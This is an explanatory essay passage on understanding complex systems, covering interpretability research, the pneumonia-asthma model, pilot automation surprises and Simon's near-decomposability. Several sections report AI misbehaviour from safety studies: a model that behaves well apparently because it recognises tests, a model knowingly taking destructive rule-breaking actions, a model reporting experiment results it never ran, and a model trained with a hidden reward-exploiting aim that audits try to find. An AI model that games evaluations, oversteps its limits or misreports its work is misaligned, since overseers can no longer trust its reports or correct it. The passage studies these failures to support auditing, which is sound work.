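If people check 300 randomly chosen descriptions and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the descriptions are wrong. For 1.3 million neurons, that still allows almost 13,000 wrong descriptions. Sampling works well for estimates about the typical neuron, like Cammarata's. It works badly for ruling out hidden structure, because one mistake in the wrong place may be enough to miss it. Sampling is least reliable if the agent that writes the descriptions has some reason to mislead, because the agent could misdescribe only the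 neurons that matter.

Testing descriptions against the network helps more than asking a second model whether they sound right. Two language models may find the same wrong explanation natural, while a test checks the explanation against when the neuron fires. Such tests can run on every description without a human reader, but they reveal only mistakes that show up in the texts tested. Agents could avoid this weakness by writing proofs instead of descriptions. A short program that people understand can check a proof of any length, so nobody would have to trust the agent that wrote it. The agents would first have to find proofs tight enough to be useful for large networks, which human researchers have not managed.

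## What can engineers do with partial understanding?

Engineers can find a fault in a system without understanding the whole system, and one fault can be enough to decide what to do. In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks made the best predictions, but the researchers decided not to try them on patients.

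Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain why in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. A common score for such models is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5. On one dataset, the networks scored 0.86, while logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a patient, scored 0.77. The project also tried a less accurate method that produces rules people can read, one of which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die than others.

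The rule described the data correctly. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent these patients home, where their risk was much higher. The researchers were sure that the networks had picked up the same pattern, because they had learned from the same data.

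The researchers knew several ways to correct a network's predictions for patients with asthma, such as retraining it without them, but they didn't know what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received more intensive care and so looked safe to send home. So a readable model led the researchers to reject one they couldn't read, because both had learned from the same patients. The project used logistic regression instead, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone could see its weight for asthma and change it.

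Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a model on 9,847 of the project's patients that was both readable and accurate. It scored 0.857 on new patients, against 0.843 for logistic regression. The networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, so the readable model roughly matched them. It adds up 56 terms, each of which depends on one fact about the patient or on a pair of facts:

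risk score = baseline + age term + asthma term + …

probability of death = 1 / (1 + e^(−risk score))

A doctor can look at a graph of each term and delete or redraw it. Suppose a patient's terms other than asthma add up to −2.0, which means a 12% chance of dying. An asthma term of −0.5 would lower this to 8%. If a doctor changed the asthma term to +0.5, the chance would be 18%.

The new model had also learned the asthma pattern, and it linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to lower risk, which the earlier project hadn't noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that early, aggressive treatment explains these patterns too, but left this for further investigation. The graphs can't show how likely an untreated patient with asthma is to die, because the hospitals usually treated such patients intensively. A doctor who redraws the asthma term therefore needs another source for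 that number. Deleting the term may not remove the whole pattern, because wheezing, for example, often accompanies asthma and has its own term.

### A perfect score on a test

The pneumonia model was small enough to read, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 is much larger. In September 2025, Anthropic's researchers tested it on 100 invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, company emails show that the model has been leaking the firm's techniques and that it could delete the evidence without leaving a record. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of the 100 scenarios, while its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, had misbehaved in about 11%.

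But in more than 80% of the scenarios, the new model also wrote that it seemed to be in a test. It might have become better behaved, or only better at recognising tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the testing report released with the model, describes an attempt to find out which by making the model less inclined to treat the scenarios as tests.

The researchers did this with steering vectors, the fixed lists of numbers that Hewitt added to a model's activations. One way to make a steering vector is to run the model on two similar sentences, one about an AI "undergoing testing" and one about an AI having a conversation, and subtract the second set of activations from the first. If the activations are (3, 1, 2) for the testing sentence and (1, 1, 3) for the conversation sentence, the vector is (2, 0, −1). To suppress the idea of testing, the researchers subtracted a multiple of this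 vector from the activations at every token. For example, subtracting half of it from (4, 2, 0) gives (3, 2, 0.5).

They tried 14 such lists, or directions. Four came from pairs of sentences and ten from a sparse autoencoder. Some of the ten were features that had become more active on test scenarios in the course of training, such as one for fake or suspicious content. Suppressing any of the 14 made the model mention testing less often. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave:

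| Scenarios | Mentioned a test | Misbehaved, unaltered | Misbehaved, with a direction suppressed | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temptations (100) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

Any strong enough disturbance might make a model misbehave, so the researchers also suppressed ten randomly chosen features with the same strength. The model didn't misbehave in any of the 100 scenarios. Recognising tests therefore probably accounted for part of the perfect score.

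The researchers reached this conclusion without knowing how the model recognises a test or how recognising one changes what it does. They used a direction that was probably related to testing, compared it with directions that probably weren't, and counted bad actions. The direction didn't have to capture the whole idea of testing. If it had captured only half, the model would still have recognised some of the tests, and the researchers would have seen a smaller effect.

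The 8% or 9% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 really misbehaves. It is the highest of 14 results, most of which were between 0% and 5%, and picking the highest tends to exaggerate the rate. Eight bad actions in 100 scenarios are also compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 4% to 15%. The true rate could be higher than any of these if the directions missed part of the model's ability to recognise tests, or lower if suppressing them also made the model reason less well, which Anthropic mentions as a possible explanation of one transcript.

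The directions may also combine the idea of testing with ideas about right and wrong. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because the sentence pairs don't mention good or bad behaviour, but can't rule it out. When the researchers measured the features in an earlier version of the model without intervening, the activations only weakly predicted its bad actions.

Anthropic still released the model. It behaved at least about as well as its predecessors even with these directions suppressed, and Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* points out that the results don't suggest the model is secretly misaligned. The experiment changed what Anthropic could conclude from a perfect score, and led the company to call for more realistic tests and to recommend examining models' internals as a standard part of testing before release.

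### Turning activations into sentences

Anthropic has continued to examine its models in this way. In June 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to do what a user wanted, and that the model's internal activity indicated that it knew it was breaking the rules. This affects the remedy, because a model that knowingly breaks a rule has a different problem from one that needs to learn it.

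By September the company was using a natural language autoencoder, which consists of two language models. One turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text. Researchers train the two together to rebuild the activation as accurately as possible, so the text has to contain information about the original. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes an AI investigator that used this tool to look for differences between what the model wrote and what was happening inside it.

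In one conversation, an early version of the model wrote two computer opponents for a browser game and told the user that the second "wins decisively" in its runs, although it could not run code. For those words, the tool produced texts describing a model that "never actually ran it in the session" and was making up an experiment. In another conversation, the model sensibly encouraged a dependent user to see friends and a therapist. The texts described this conversation as a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned a test.

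Anyone who knew that the model couldn't run code could have spotted the invented results without this tool. The tool adds a hypothesis about whether the model was mistaken or making things up. That hypothesis needs further testing, because the activations contain a lot of information about the conversation, and the model that writes the texts may itself have inferred from it that no experiment took place. The investigator also looked mostly at conversations that other monitoring had already flagged, so its findings can't show how often such incidents happen. Anthropic didn't consider any of them a sign of serious misalignment.

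### Four teams and a planted aim

When a company investigates its own new model, it is hard to tell how good the investigation was, because nobody knows the right answer beforehand. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues avoided this problem by giving a model a hidden objective for investigators to find. The objective involved reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers taught a language model about a number of errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model began to exploit the others too, without being rewarded for it, so it had apparently acquired a general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly.

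Four teams who knew nothing about this training then examined the model for worrying behaviour and its causes. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three discovered the aim. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not discover it. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to draw out revealing answers, and searches of the training data, among other methods.

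A sparse autoencoder can help an auditor trace a model's odd behaviour to its source in the training data. The auditor notes which features are active during the behaviour, then looks for training texts that activate the same features. In this case, that could lead from a strange recipe to a text about reward models. Searching the training data by meaning later turned out to work well too, and it doesn't require looking inside the model.

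The three successful teams had both the weights and the data, so we can't tell from the comparison with the fourth team which of the two made the difference. OpenAI's staff traced the goblins to a reward by studying only outputs and training data, which suggests that the data may matter a great deal. The audit does show that people can identify a model's aim without understanding most of how the model works, including how it writes recipes.

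### Sparse autoencoders against simpler tools

Simple methods have also done well in direct comparisons. Engineers often want to use a model's activations to detect something, such as a user's intent to harm. The usual tool is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and flags a detection if the total is high enough. Engineers fit the weights using labelled examples.

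Researchers had good reason to expect a probe to work better on a sparse autoencoder's features than on raw activations. A probe on raw activations can use thousands of numbers, and may rely on accidental details of the training examples. A probe that uses only a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to do this, so it should work better on unfamiliar text.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on harmful requests. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts, some of which used tricks to get round a model's safety training, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with tricks that weren't in the training data. The ordinary probe scored 0.999 on these unfamiliar prompts, by the same kind of measure as in the pneumonia study. Probes that used a single feature did much worse. Those that used about 20 features could fit the training examples but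 lost more accuracy than the ordinary probe on the unfamiliar prompts.

This was partly because the sparse autoencoder had lost relevant information. When the researchers trained ordinary probes on activations rebuilt from the features, the score on unfamiliar prompts fell by 0.04 to 0.05. They also suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few features, and that a sparse autoencoder represents accidental details just as readily as important ones. If so, being able to read the features doesn't make them any more reliable.

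One failure could be bad luck, but Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on 113 datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. The tasks ranged from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. They imagined an engineer who tries five ordinary methods on each task and keeps the one that does best on data held back from training, then added probes based on sparse autoencoders to the options. With plenty of balanced data, the engineer chose the new probes for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score on fresh data was slightly lower than without them.

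The researchers also made the tasks harder by using as few as two training examples, making one answer much rarer than the other, or mislabeling up to half of the examples at random. The sparse autoencoders did not meaningfully improve results on average in any of these conditions. On eight datasets where the test text differed from the training text, for example because it was in another language, they often did worse than an ordinary probe. The team had been more hopeful a few months earlier, but in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* they describe their results as "now substantially more negative".

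Sparse autoencoders have also disappointed people who wanted to remove knowledge from a model. Kantamneni and colleagues cite an experiment by Farrell and colleagues that tried to stop a model using its knowledge about biological weapons by fixing the values of related features. This worked less well than existing methods. But switching off features was the best way to stop a model writing regular expressions, a compact notation for searching text, when there were few labelled examples. Smith and colleagues also mention promising results on removing knowledge from image generators, but think most of the clear successes involve rather narrow or artificial tasks.

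The same features were more useful for noticing things nobody was looking for. When Smith and colleagues checked which features best separated harmful from harmless prompts, they found that one of the best responded to question marks. The harmful prompts were all instructions, so every question in the data was harmless, and a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. The researchers corrected this and similar faults before the main comparison. The corrections also helped the ordinary probes, so the comparison somewhat understates what the sparse autoencoder contributed.

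But an engineer can find such faults without one. Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results by reading the texts to which an ordinary probe responded most strongly. The Google DeepMind team still thinks sparse autoencoders are useful for exploring puzzling behaviour, but that the field should put less effort into them than it has. That seems fair, because these comparisons mostly tested how well people could detect something they had already defined. Engineers who have labelled examples of what they want to detect can train a probe directly. An unlabelled list of features is most useful when they don't yet know what to look for.

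### Finding a fault and ruling one out

A wrong hypothesis does little harm if it is easy to test. If the question-mark feature had responded to something else, Smith and colleagues would have found out as soon as they read the prompts. Similarly, someone who finds a fault doesn't need to know about the rest of the system. For example, nothing they discovered elsewhere would make the asthma rule safe for deciding whom to send home.

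Ruling out a fault is harder, because the fault may be in the part that nobody understands. If 100 out of 1,000 models have a hidden aim, an audit that detects three quarters of such aims and never raises a false alarm will catch 75 of those models and clear the other 25 along with the 900 harmless ones. Any hidden aim this audit finds is real. A negative result is useful but isn't proof, since it lowers the chance that a model has a hidden aim from 10% to 25/925, or 2.7%.

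Nobody knows how often an audit of a real model would succeed. In the experiment by Marks and colleagues, all three teams with full access found the aim, but that result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%. At that rate, a model that passed the audit would still have a 6.5% chance of hiding something. Repeating the audit would help if each attempt could fail for a different reason, but it would help much less if every team relied on the same sparse autoencoder and it lacked the relevant feature.

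Anthropic was in this position with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers looked through the features that had changed during training and found none related to deception or secrecy, but acknowledged that this "does not conclusively rule" out strategic deception. A year later, Anthropic warned that a sufficiently clever model could fool its assessment. A fault that hides is worse than the one in the example, because the audit is then least likely to succeed on the models where it matters most. (Partial understanding can also make people too sure that they would have noticed.)

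How much engineers need to understand before changing a system depends on what the change is for. Suppressing a direction for an experiment is fairly safe, since nobody has to rely on the altered model, and side effects matter only if they could explain the result. If Anthropic wanted to release a model with a direction permanently suppressed, it would have to show that this did no harm in millions of unfamiliar conversations, which again means showing that a fault is absent. Changing the asthma term in the pneumonia model is easier to justify, because it alters predictions only for patients with asthma, by an amount a doctor can work out.

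People can sometimes rule out a fault by reading every part of a system. A doctor could go through all 56 terms of the pneumonia model and check that none of the others treats a dangerous illness as a reason to send someone home. Caruana and colleagues used the same method to predict which patients would soon have to return to hospital, but that model had 4,456 terms. They looked at its predictions for three patients and discussed the six most important terms for each, rather than trying to examine the whole model. Often fewer than 100 terms matter for any one patient, so a doctor could check a single prediction even if nobody had checked the whole model.

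## When does partial understanding mislead?

People can overestimate how well they understand familiar objects. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested this in 2002, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a scale from 1 to 7, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood 48 things, including zippers and can openers, then wrote a step-by-step account of how four of them work. After that they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again, giving lower ratings than they had at first.

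Other researchers later calculated from two of the studies that the average drop was about half a standard deviation (0.49), or about 0.7 points if the standard deviation of the ratings is 1.5 points. Rozenblit and Keil called the overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for national capitals, film plots or recipes. This makes sense, because people notice at once when they can't name a capital, but they can use a zipper without noticing that they can't explain it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce what it does. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to pair it with a phone, and has little interest in radio waves.

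Training doesn't necessarily remove the illusion of understanding. Gaviria and Corredor cite a study in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, but not everyday topics. Easy access to answers may make the illusion worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* warns that people may mistake what they could get from a search engine or an AI for their own knowledge. An engineer with access to a million machine-written descriptions of neurons could make the same mistake.

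Later studies have found the illusion again, including three with 607 people in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024). But explaining may work differently from how Rozenblit and Keil thought. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023), people rated how well they understood six devices, explained one, and rated all six again. If explaining a zipper shows people only what they don't know about zippers, their ratings for helicopters should stay the same. In the second experiment, the average rating fell from 3.47 to 3.11 for the explained device and from 3.47 to 3.03 for the other five. Ratings also fell, from 3.56 to 3.37, in a comparison group that copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining a device.

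So about half of the drop for the explained device would probably have happened anyway. In a third experiment, which added snow, earthquakes and economic policy, ratings for the explained item fell by 0.21 and the copying group's ratings fell by 0.15. Trying to explain something seems to make people a little more modest in general, but does less to show them which part of the zipper they don't understand. A lower rating is also only a change of opinion, and could be wrong.

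### Surprised pilots

People who operate complex machines get more feedback than people who rate their understanding of zippers, since a machine they misunderstand may do something they didn't expect. Researchers call this unexpected behavior an automation surprise. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied such surprises among airline pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300. The plane's flight management system can follow a programmed route by itself, and it has many modes, some of which change without a command from the pilot.

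In a survey, 135 pilots described incidents with the system. One crew had programmed a cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000. They did not change the cruise altitude in the computer. When they reached the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots before they worked out why. They then started the descent themselves, and the computer put the aircraft into a dive at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the planned path, which took it up to its maximum speed.

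Sarter and Woods then put 20 pilots in a simulator for a one-hour flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown this kind of aircraft for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training for it. Fewer than six of the 20 had trouble with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. But more than 14 gave wrong or incomplete answers on each of seven less routine matters.

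When asked how they would abandon a takeoff at 40 knots, 16 of 20 pilots said they would pull the throttles back, reverse the engines and brake. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the levers forward again unless the pilot disconnects it. Only four pilots said they would disconnect it, and one of them didn't know why this was necessary. Above 64 knots, a pilot can pull the levers back without disconnecting it, so the other 16 pilots' understanding of the system was right for most of the takeoff run but wrong for the start.

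The pilots also had to say how they would leave the automatic approach mode if air traffic control suddenly told them to turn away from other traffic. Seven knew no way to do it. Another seven named at least one method that works and at least one that doesn't, so they might have lost time trying the wrong one first.

A mental model is a person's working picture of how a system behaves. On an ordinary flight, a pilot with a faulty model expects the same things and presses the same buttons as a pilot with a correct one, so the fault stays hidden. If a situation that would reveal it comes up once in 5,000 flights, a pilot who makes 400 flights a year would meet it about once every twelve years. Researchers found that pilots also avoided the modes they found confusing and relied on a few familiar methods. This was sensible, but it gave them fewer chances to learn. One pilot told the researchers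 afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

The sample was small, and for some of the rare events the pilots only had to say what they would do, though some might have acted correctly by reflex. But the displays gave them little help. When the simulator cut the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway, the warning consisted mainly of some symbols disappearing from a screen. Some pilots looking straight at that screen took several minutes to notice.

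### Readable models and large errors

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether showing people a model's workings helps them avoid such mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model added a set amount for each feature of an apartment, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some people saw these amounts, and others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two features or eight, but everyone saw the same apartments with the same predictions.

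People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were better at guessing its predictions, so by one common test they understood it better. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model as a black box. Following the predictions more closely would have helped, because the model was more accurate than its users on ordinary apartments.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the model's estimate, which was far too much. People who could see the model's weights, including the $350,000 per bathroom, corrected this error less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened when the researchers repeated the experiment with all prices divided by ten.

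Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers had distracted people from the odd apartment. They tested this on another 800 people by telling half of them that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among people who weren't told, those who saw the weights again did worse. When people were told, both those who saw the weights and those who didn't corrected the model more, and the researchers could no longer detect a difference between them.

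The participants were members of the public using one simple model, and professionals might do better. The weights did help the researchers, who used them to work out which apartments the model would get badly wrong. The team that found the asthma rule in the pneumonia data was also looking for problems. People who only wanted a price for the next apartment had little reason to look for them. A readable model can therefore help people find where it will fail, even if it hinders them when they are busy using it.

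### Advice that comes with reasons

Most AI systems now explain their outputs in sentences rather than weights. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from a language model that was right in 75% of the cases in the pool. Everyone saw the model's overall verdict. Some also saw a written explanation, some saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, and some saw both.

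| Added to the overall verdict | Accepted correct advice | Rejected wrong advice | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| Separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| Explanation | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| Both | 77% | 35% | 67% |

People who saw more accepted more of the correct advice, but they didn't get better at spotting the wrong advice. Those who saw explanations rejected 38% of the wrong advice, compared with 40% for those who didn't, a difference well within chance. With separate verdicts, the share rejected fell from 42% to 36%, a drop less likely to be due to chance. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the model was right equally often whether or not the two verdicts agreed. People were still more willing to accept its advice when they saw the verdicts agree, and seeing them disagree made no difference.

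All four groups would have done better by accepting all of the model's advice, which would have scored about 75%. The gain from 62% to 67% also depends on how accurate the model was. If it had been right only half the time and people had behaved the same way, the groups that saw the least and the most would both have scored about 56%. If it had been right 40% of the time, the group that saw the least would have been slightly ahead. An explanation that makes people agree with an adviser more often is useful when the adviser is usually right, but it doesn't help them recognize when the adviser is wrong.

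People also seem to judge a model's reasoning by whether they agree with its answer. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants read flawed chains of reasoning. Those who agreed with the model's answer trusted it more and noticed fewer of the errors.

### A chip whose wiring everyone knows

Researchers study systems for much longer than a shopper looks at a used car, and they can do experiments. But with a brain or a neural network, they usually have no correct answer to check their conclusions against. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore applied popular neuroscience methods to a classic computer chip, which engineers understand at every level from the logic down to the transistors. The organisers of the audit for a planted aim also knew the answer beforehand.

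In one test, Jonas and Kording simulated the chip running three video games and removed its transistors one at a time. Some removals stopped only *Donkey Kong*. The transistors involved do small general jobs, such as part of an addition, that the game happened to need, but a neuroscientist who got this result from a brain might report a *Donkey Kong* area. Testing a fourth game would probably have changed which transistors seemed specific to *Donkey Kong*. According to *A dynamical perspective*, a review of methods in cell biology, these techniques could not produce a satisfying explanation of how the chip worked.

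The result shows that these methods can give tidy findings about a system without revealing how it works, and that more data of the same kind might not help. Because brains work differently from chips, the result doesn't show that the methods fail on brains too.

### Neurons that change their meaning

Partial understanding of a neural network can also mislead. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most activated single neurons in an early language model from Google. A neuron's top sentences could suggest a clear, simple meaning in one collection of text and a different meaning in another.

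"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" attributes the illusion that a neuron detects one simple concept partly to the geometry of the model's activations and partly to the text collections researchers use, each of which covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 when a sentence mentions a year, 3 when it makes a polite request, and 5 when it does both. An encyclopedia contains many years and no polite requests, so the sentences that activate the neuron most all mention years, and the researcher concludes that it detects dates. In a collection of letters to a bank that contain polite requests but no years, the same neuron seems to detect politeness. Each description is accurate for its own collection, so adding more encyclopedia articles wouldn't reveal the problem.

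A simplified copy of a whole network can mislead in the same way. Researchers often make such a copy by compressing the network's activations, either keeping only the few directions in which they vary most or sorting them into groups, and then study the copy. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained networks on tasks such as matching brackets, where "([])" is correct and "([)]" is not. The simplified versions matched the originals well on familiar kinds of input, but less well on inputs that required the network to generalise.

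This could happen with brackets, for example. If the familiar examples never have more than ten brackets open, a simplification can treat "ten open" and "eleven open" as the same state without losing any accuracy. The difference appears only when someone tries a deeper example. In some of the researchers' tests, the original network handled the new inputs and the simplified one failed, but in others the simplified one did better. The second case is more dangerous for anyone who uses the simplified version to decide whether the network is safe, because that version would behave well on the inputs where the network fails.

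Ablation measures how well a network does without a part, so even on familiar inputs it can mislead about what the part normally does if the network compensates for its absence. In the name task, the second copier takes over when the first is switched off, so a researcher who switched off only the first might conclude that it had been idle when it had been doing all the copying.

Researchers can mistake a sound explanation for an illusion. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argued that a popular way of locating information in a network can produce false explanations. The method replaces part of the network's activations on one input with the same part from another input, to see whether the answer changes accordingly. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that even intuitive and desirable explanations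 count as illusions under Makelov's definition. They also attributed the illusions that Makelov's team had seen in practice to how the team trained and evaluated the method. Researchers therefore need to check a test for false explanations on explanations they have good reason to accept.

### Evidence from one place

In most of these cases, people formed an account of a system in one set of circumstances and tested it only there. The pilots learned their system on ordinary flights and confirmed their understanding on more ordinary flights. The researcher with the encyclopedia did the same with sentences. The zipper also fits fairly well, since people test their knowledge of it by using it, which doesn't require knowing the mechanism.

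Correct predictions can accumulate without showing which account of a system is right. Suppose an engineer thinks two accounts are equally likely, and both predict the same result for each familiar input. After 10,000 familiar inputs have given the predicted results, the two accounts are still equally likely. But to an engineer who has thought of only one of them, that account will look as though it has passed 10,000 tests.

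In the apartment experiment, by contrast, people already had an accurate account of the model, since its correct weights were on the screen. They needed to notice that the apartment was odd. Correcting false accounts of a model may therefore do nothing to reduce inattention.

### Which remedies help?

**Tests on unfamiliar inputs** have the best record. Bolukbasi, Friedman and their colleagues used them to find the illusions, and Sarter and Woods used them to find faults that remained after thousands of hours of flying. It is less certain that finding faults leads to better decisions. Sarter and Woods recommended continuing training with unusual situations but didn't test it. The strongest evidence that people decide better comes from the message about the odd apartment, because Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues assigned it at random. But they chose the apartment knowing it was odd. In ordinary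 use, unusual cases would have to be recognised automatically, which they suggested but left for future work. No one can try every kind of unfamiliar input, so an account that holds in two collections of text may also fail in a third.

**Writing down predictions in advance** makes it harder to explain away a surprise. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, argues that this practice and formal models are well suited to exposing false understanding in science. This is an argument rather than a trial result, but two studies provide good examples. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues predicted that people would follow a simple, readable model more closely, and Mishra and colleagues predicted that separate verdicts would help most when they disagreed. Both teams registered their predictions beforehand and had to report that the predictions were wrong. Predictions about familiar inputs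 would have revealed much less, since a false account also fits those.

Users of a model can do something similar by making their own estimate first. In the third apartment experiment, people priced every apartment before they heard about the model, and those who then saw its weights no longer did worse. This is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from comparing separate experiments, which also differed in other ways.

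**Random baselines** catch a different mistake, accepting a result that would have appeared whether or not the claim was true. Researchers can check interpretability methods for this mistake by running them on networks with random weights, and Anthropic guarded against it in the experiment on test recognition by including randomly chosen features. For the illusion of explanatory depth, the baseline was the group who copied out the description of a bedroom. Without that group, Meyers and colleagues would have estimated the effect of explaining at about twice its real size. But a baseline can't show that an account is too narrow. For example, the neuron that seemed to detect dates would easily beat a random one on more text from the encyclopedia.

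**A written record of what nobody understands** would resemble the way Arbesman's field biologists keep track of their assumptions. Common sense supports the idea more than experiments do. Asking people to write an explanation slightly lowers their ratings of their own understanding, but nobody in those experiments had to make a decision afterwards, so it is unclear whether they would have acted more carefully. The pilots' answers also suggest that such a record would be incomplete, because people can't list gaps they have never noticed. It is easier to record the conditions under which an account has been tested, such as which collections of text were used, which speeds were tried, or which parts were switched off together. For example, a pilot who has never thought about an aborted takeoff at 40 knots doesn't know that he would get it wrong, but he could still record that he has never practised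 one.

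## How can systems be built so that engineers can understand them a part at a time?

The usual way to make a system easier to learn is to divide it into parts that people can study separately. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon, an economist who also helped to found AI research, explained that this works when a system is nearly decomposable. The components within each part of such a system interact strongly with each other but only weakly with components in other parts.

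Simon's example is a building that loses no heat to the outside. Thick walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose there are two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each. Every hour, each cubicle's temperature moves 40% of the way towards that of its neighbour in the same room, and 1% of the way towards that of the cubicle on the other side of the thick wall. In degrees:

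| Time | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 20 | 17 | 13 |
| After 3 hours | 24.7 | 24.7 | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| After 100 hours | 20.7 | 20.7 | 19.3 | 19.3 |

Someone who studies room A and ignores room B will predict that both of A's cubicles reach 25 degrees and stay there. This is wrong by only 0.3 degrees after three hours, but by 4.3 after 100 hours. To correct the prediction, they need just one fact about room B, its average temperature of 15. Room A's average will be the same whether B's cubicles started at 17 and 13 or at 25 and 5. Simon stated the general principle that each part of a nearly decomposable system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run.

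The approximation fails if the links between rooms are too strong. If each cubicle moved 20% of the way towards the one across the wall, room A would be at about 21 degrees after three hours, and the prediction of 25 would be useless. Many weak links can do the same damage, because twenty links of 1% are together as strong as one of 20%. Averages can also hide something important. Suppose a sprinkler in B1 goes off when B1 reaches 40 degrees, and floods the building. If B1 is at 40 and B2 is at 4, the building floods even though room B's average is only 22. Heat flows in proportion to differences in temperature, so small causes have small effects, but computer programs contain many conditions like the sprinkler's, where a small change can have a large effect.

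Simon admitted that very few imaginable systems are nearly decomposable, but he thought they are common in nature and explained why with a story about two watchmakers. One builds each 1,000-part watch in one go, and an unfinished watch falls apart whenever he stops to answer the telephone. The other builds stable units of ten parts and combines those. If there is a 1% chance of a call as each part is added, Simon calculated, the first watchmaker needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. Systems that grow out of stable units therefore have time to form. He added that people may fail to notice or understand the complex systems that aren't built this way.

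Later writers have found gaps in Simon's account. *Simon on complexity* (2013) judges it significantly incomplete as a theory of social life compared with later work on systems whose members adapt to one another. Konrad Hinsen argues on his blog that the architecture Simon described isn't common in software and that today's tools don't seem to support it. If he is right, engineers who want this architecture have to build it deliberately.

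### Modules and layers

A module is a part of a program that the other parts may use only through a short list of requests, called its interface. A payroll program might have a tax module that takes a country, a month and a salary and returns the tax due. A newcomer can learn how the program calculates tax without reading the code that prints payslips, and can expect a change inside the module to affect the rest of the program only through the tax it returns.

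If any two of a program's 100 parts may interact, there are 4,950 pairs to think about. If the parts form ten modules of ten, and modules interact only as wholes, there are 45 pairs inside each module and 45 pairs of modules, or 495 altogether. Modules also make testing easier, because a programmer can check one, such as the tax module, by itself. Simon illustrated the benefit of checking parts separately with a safe that has ten dials with 100 settings each. A thief who tries combinations blindly will need about fifty billion billion attempts on average, but only about 500 if each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting.

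This arithmetic assumes that modules affect each other only through their interfaces. If the tax module also changes a file that the payslip module reads, a newcomer who reads only the interface will miss that dependency. The evidence that modules help people understand real programs comes mostly from long experience. In *Programming as Theory Building*, the computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) complained that nobody seemed to have satisfactorily studied whether any programming method works, partly because controlled experiments would cost so much.

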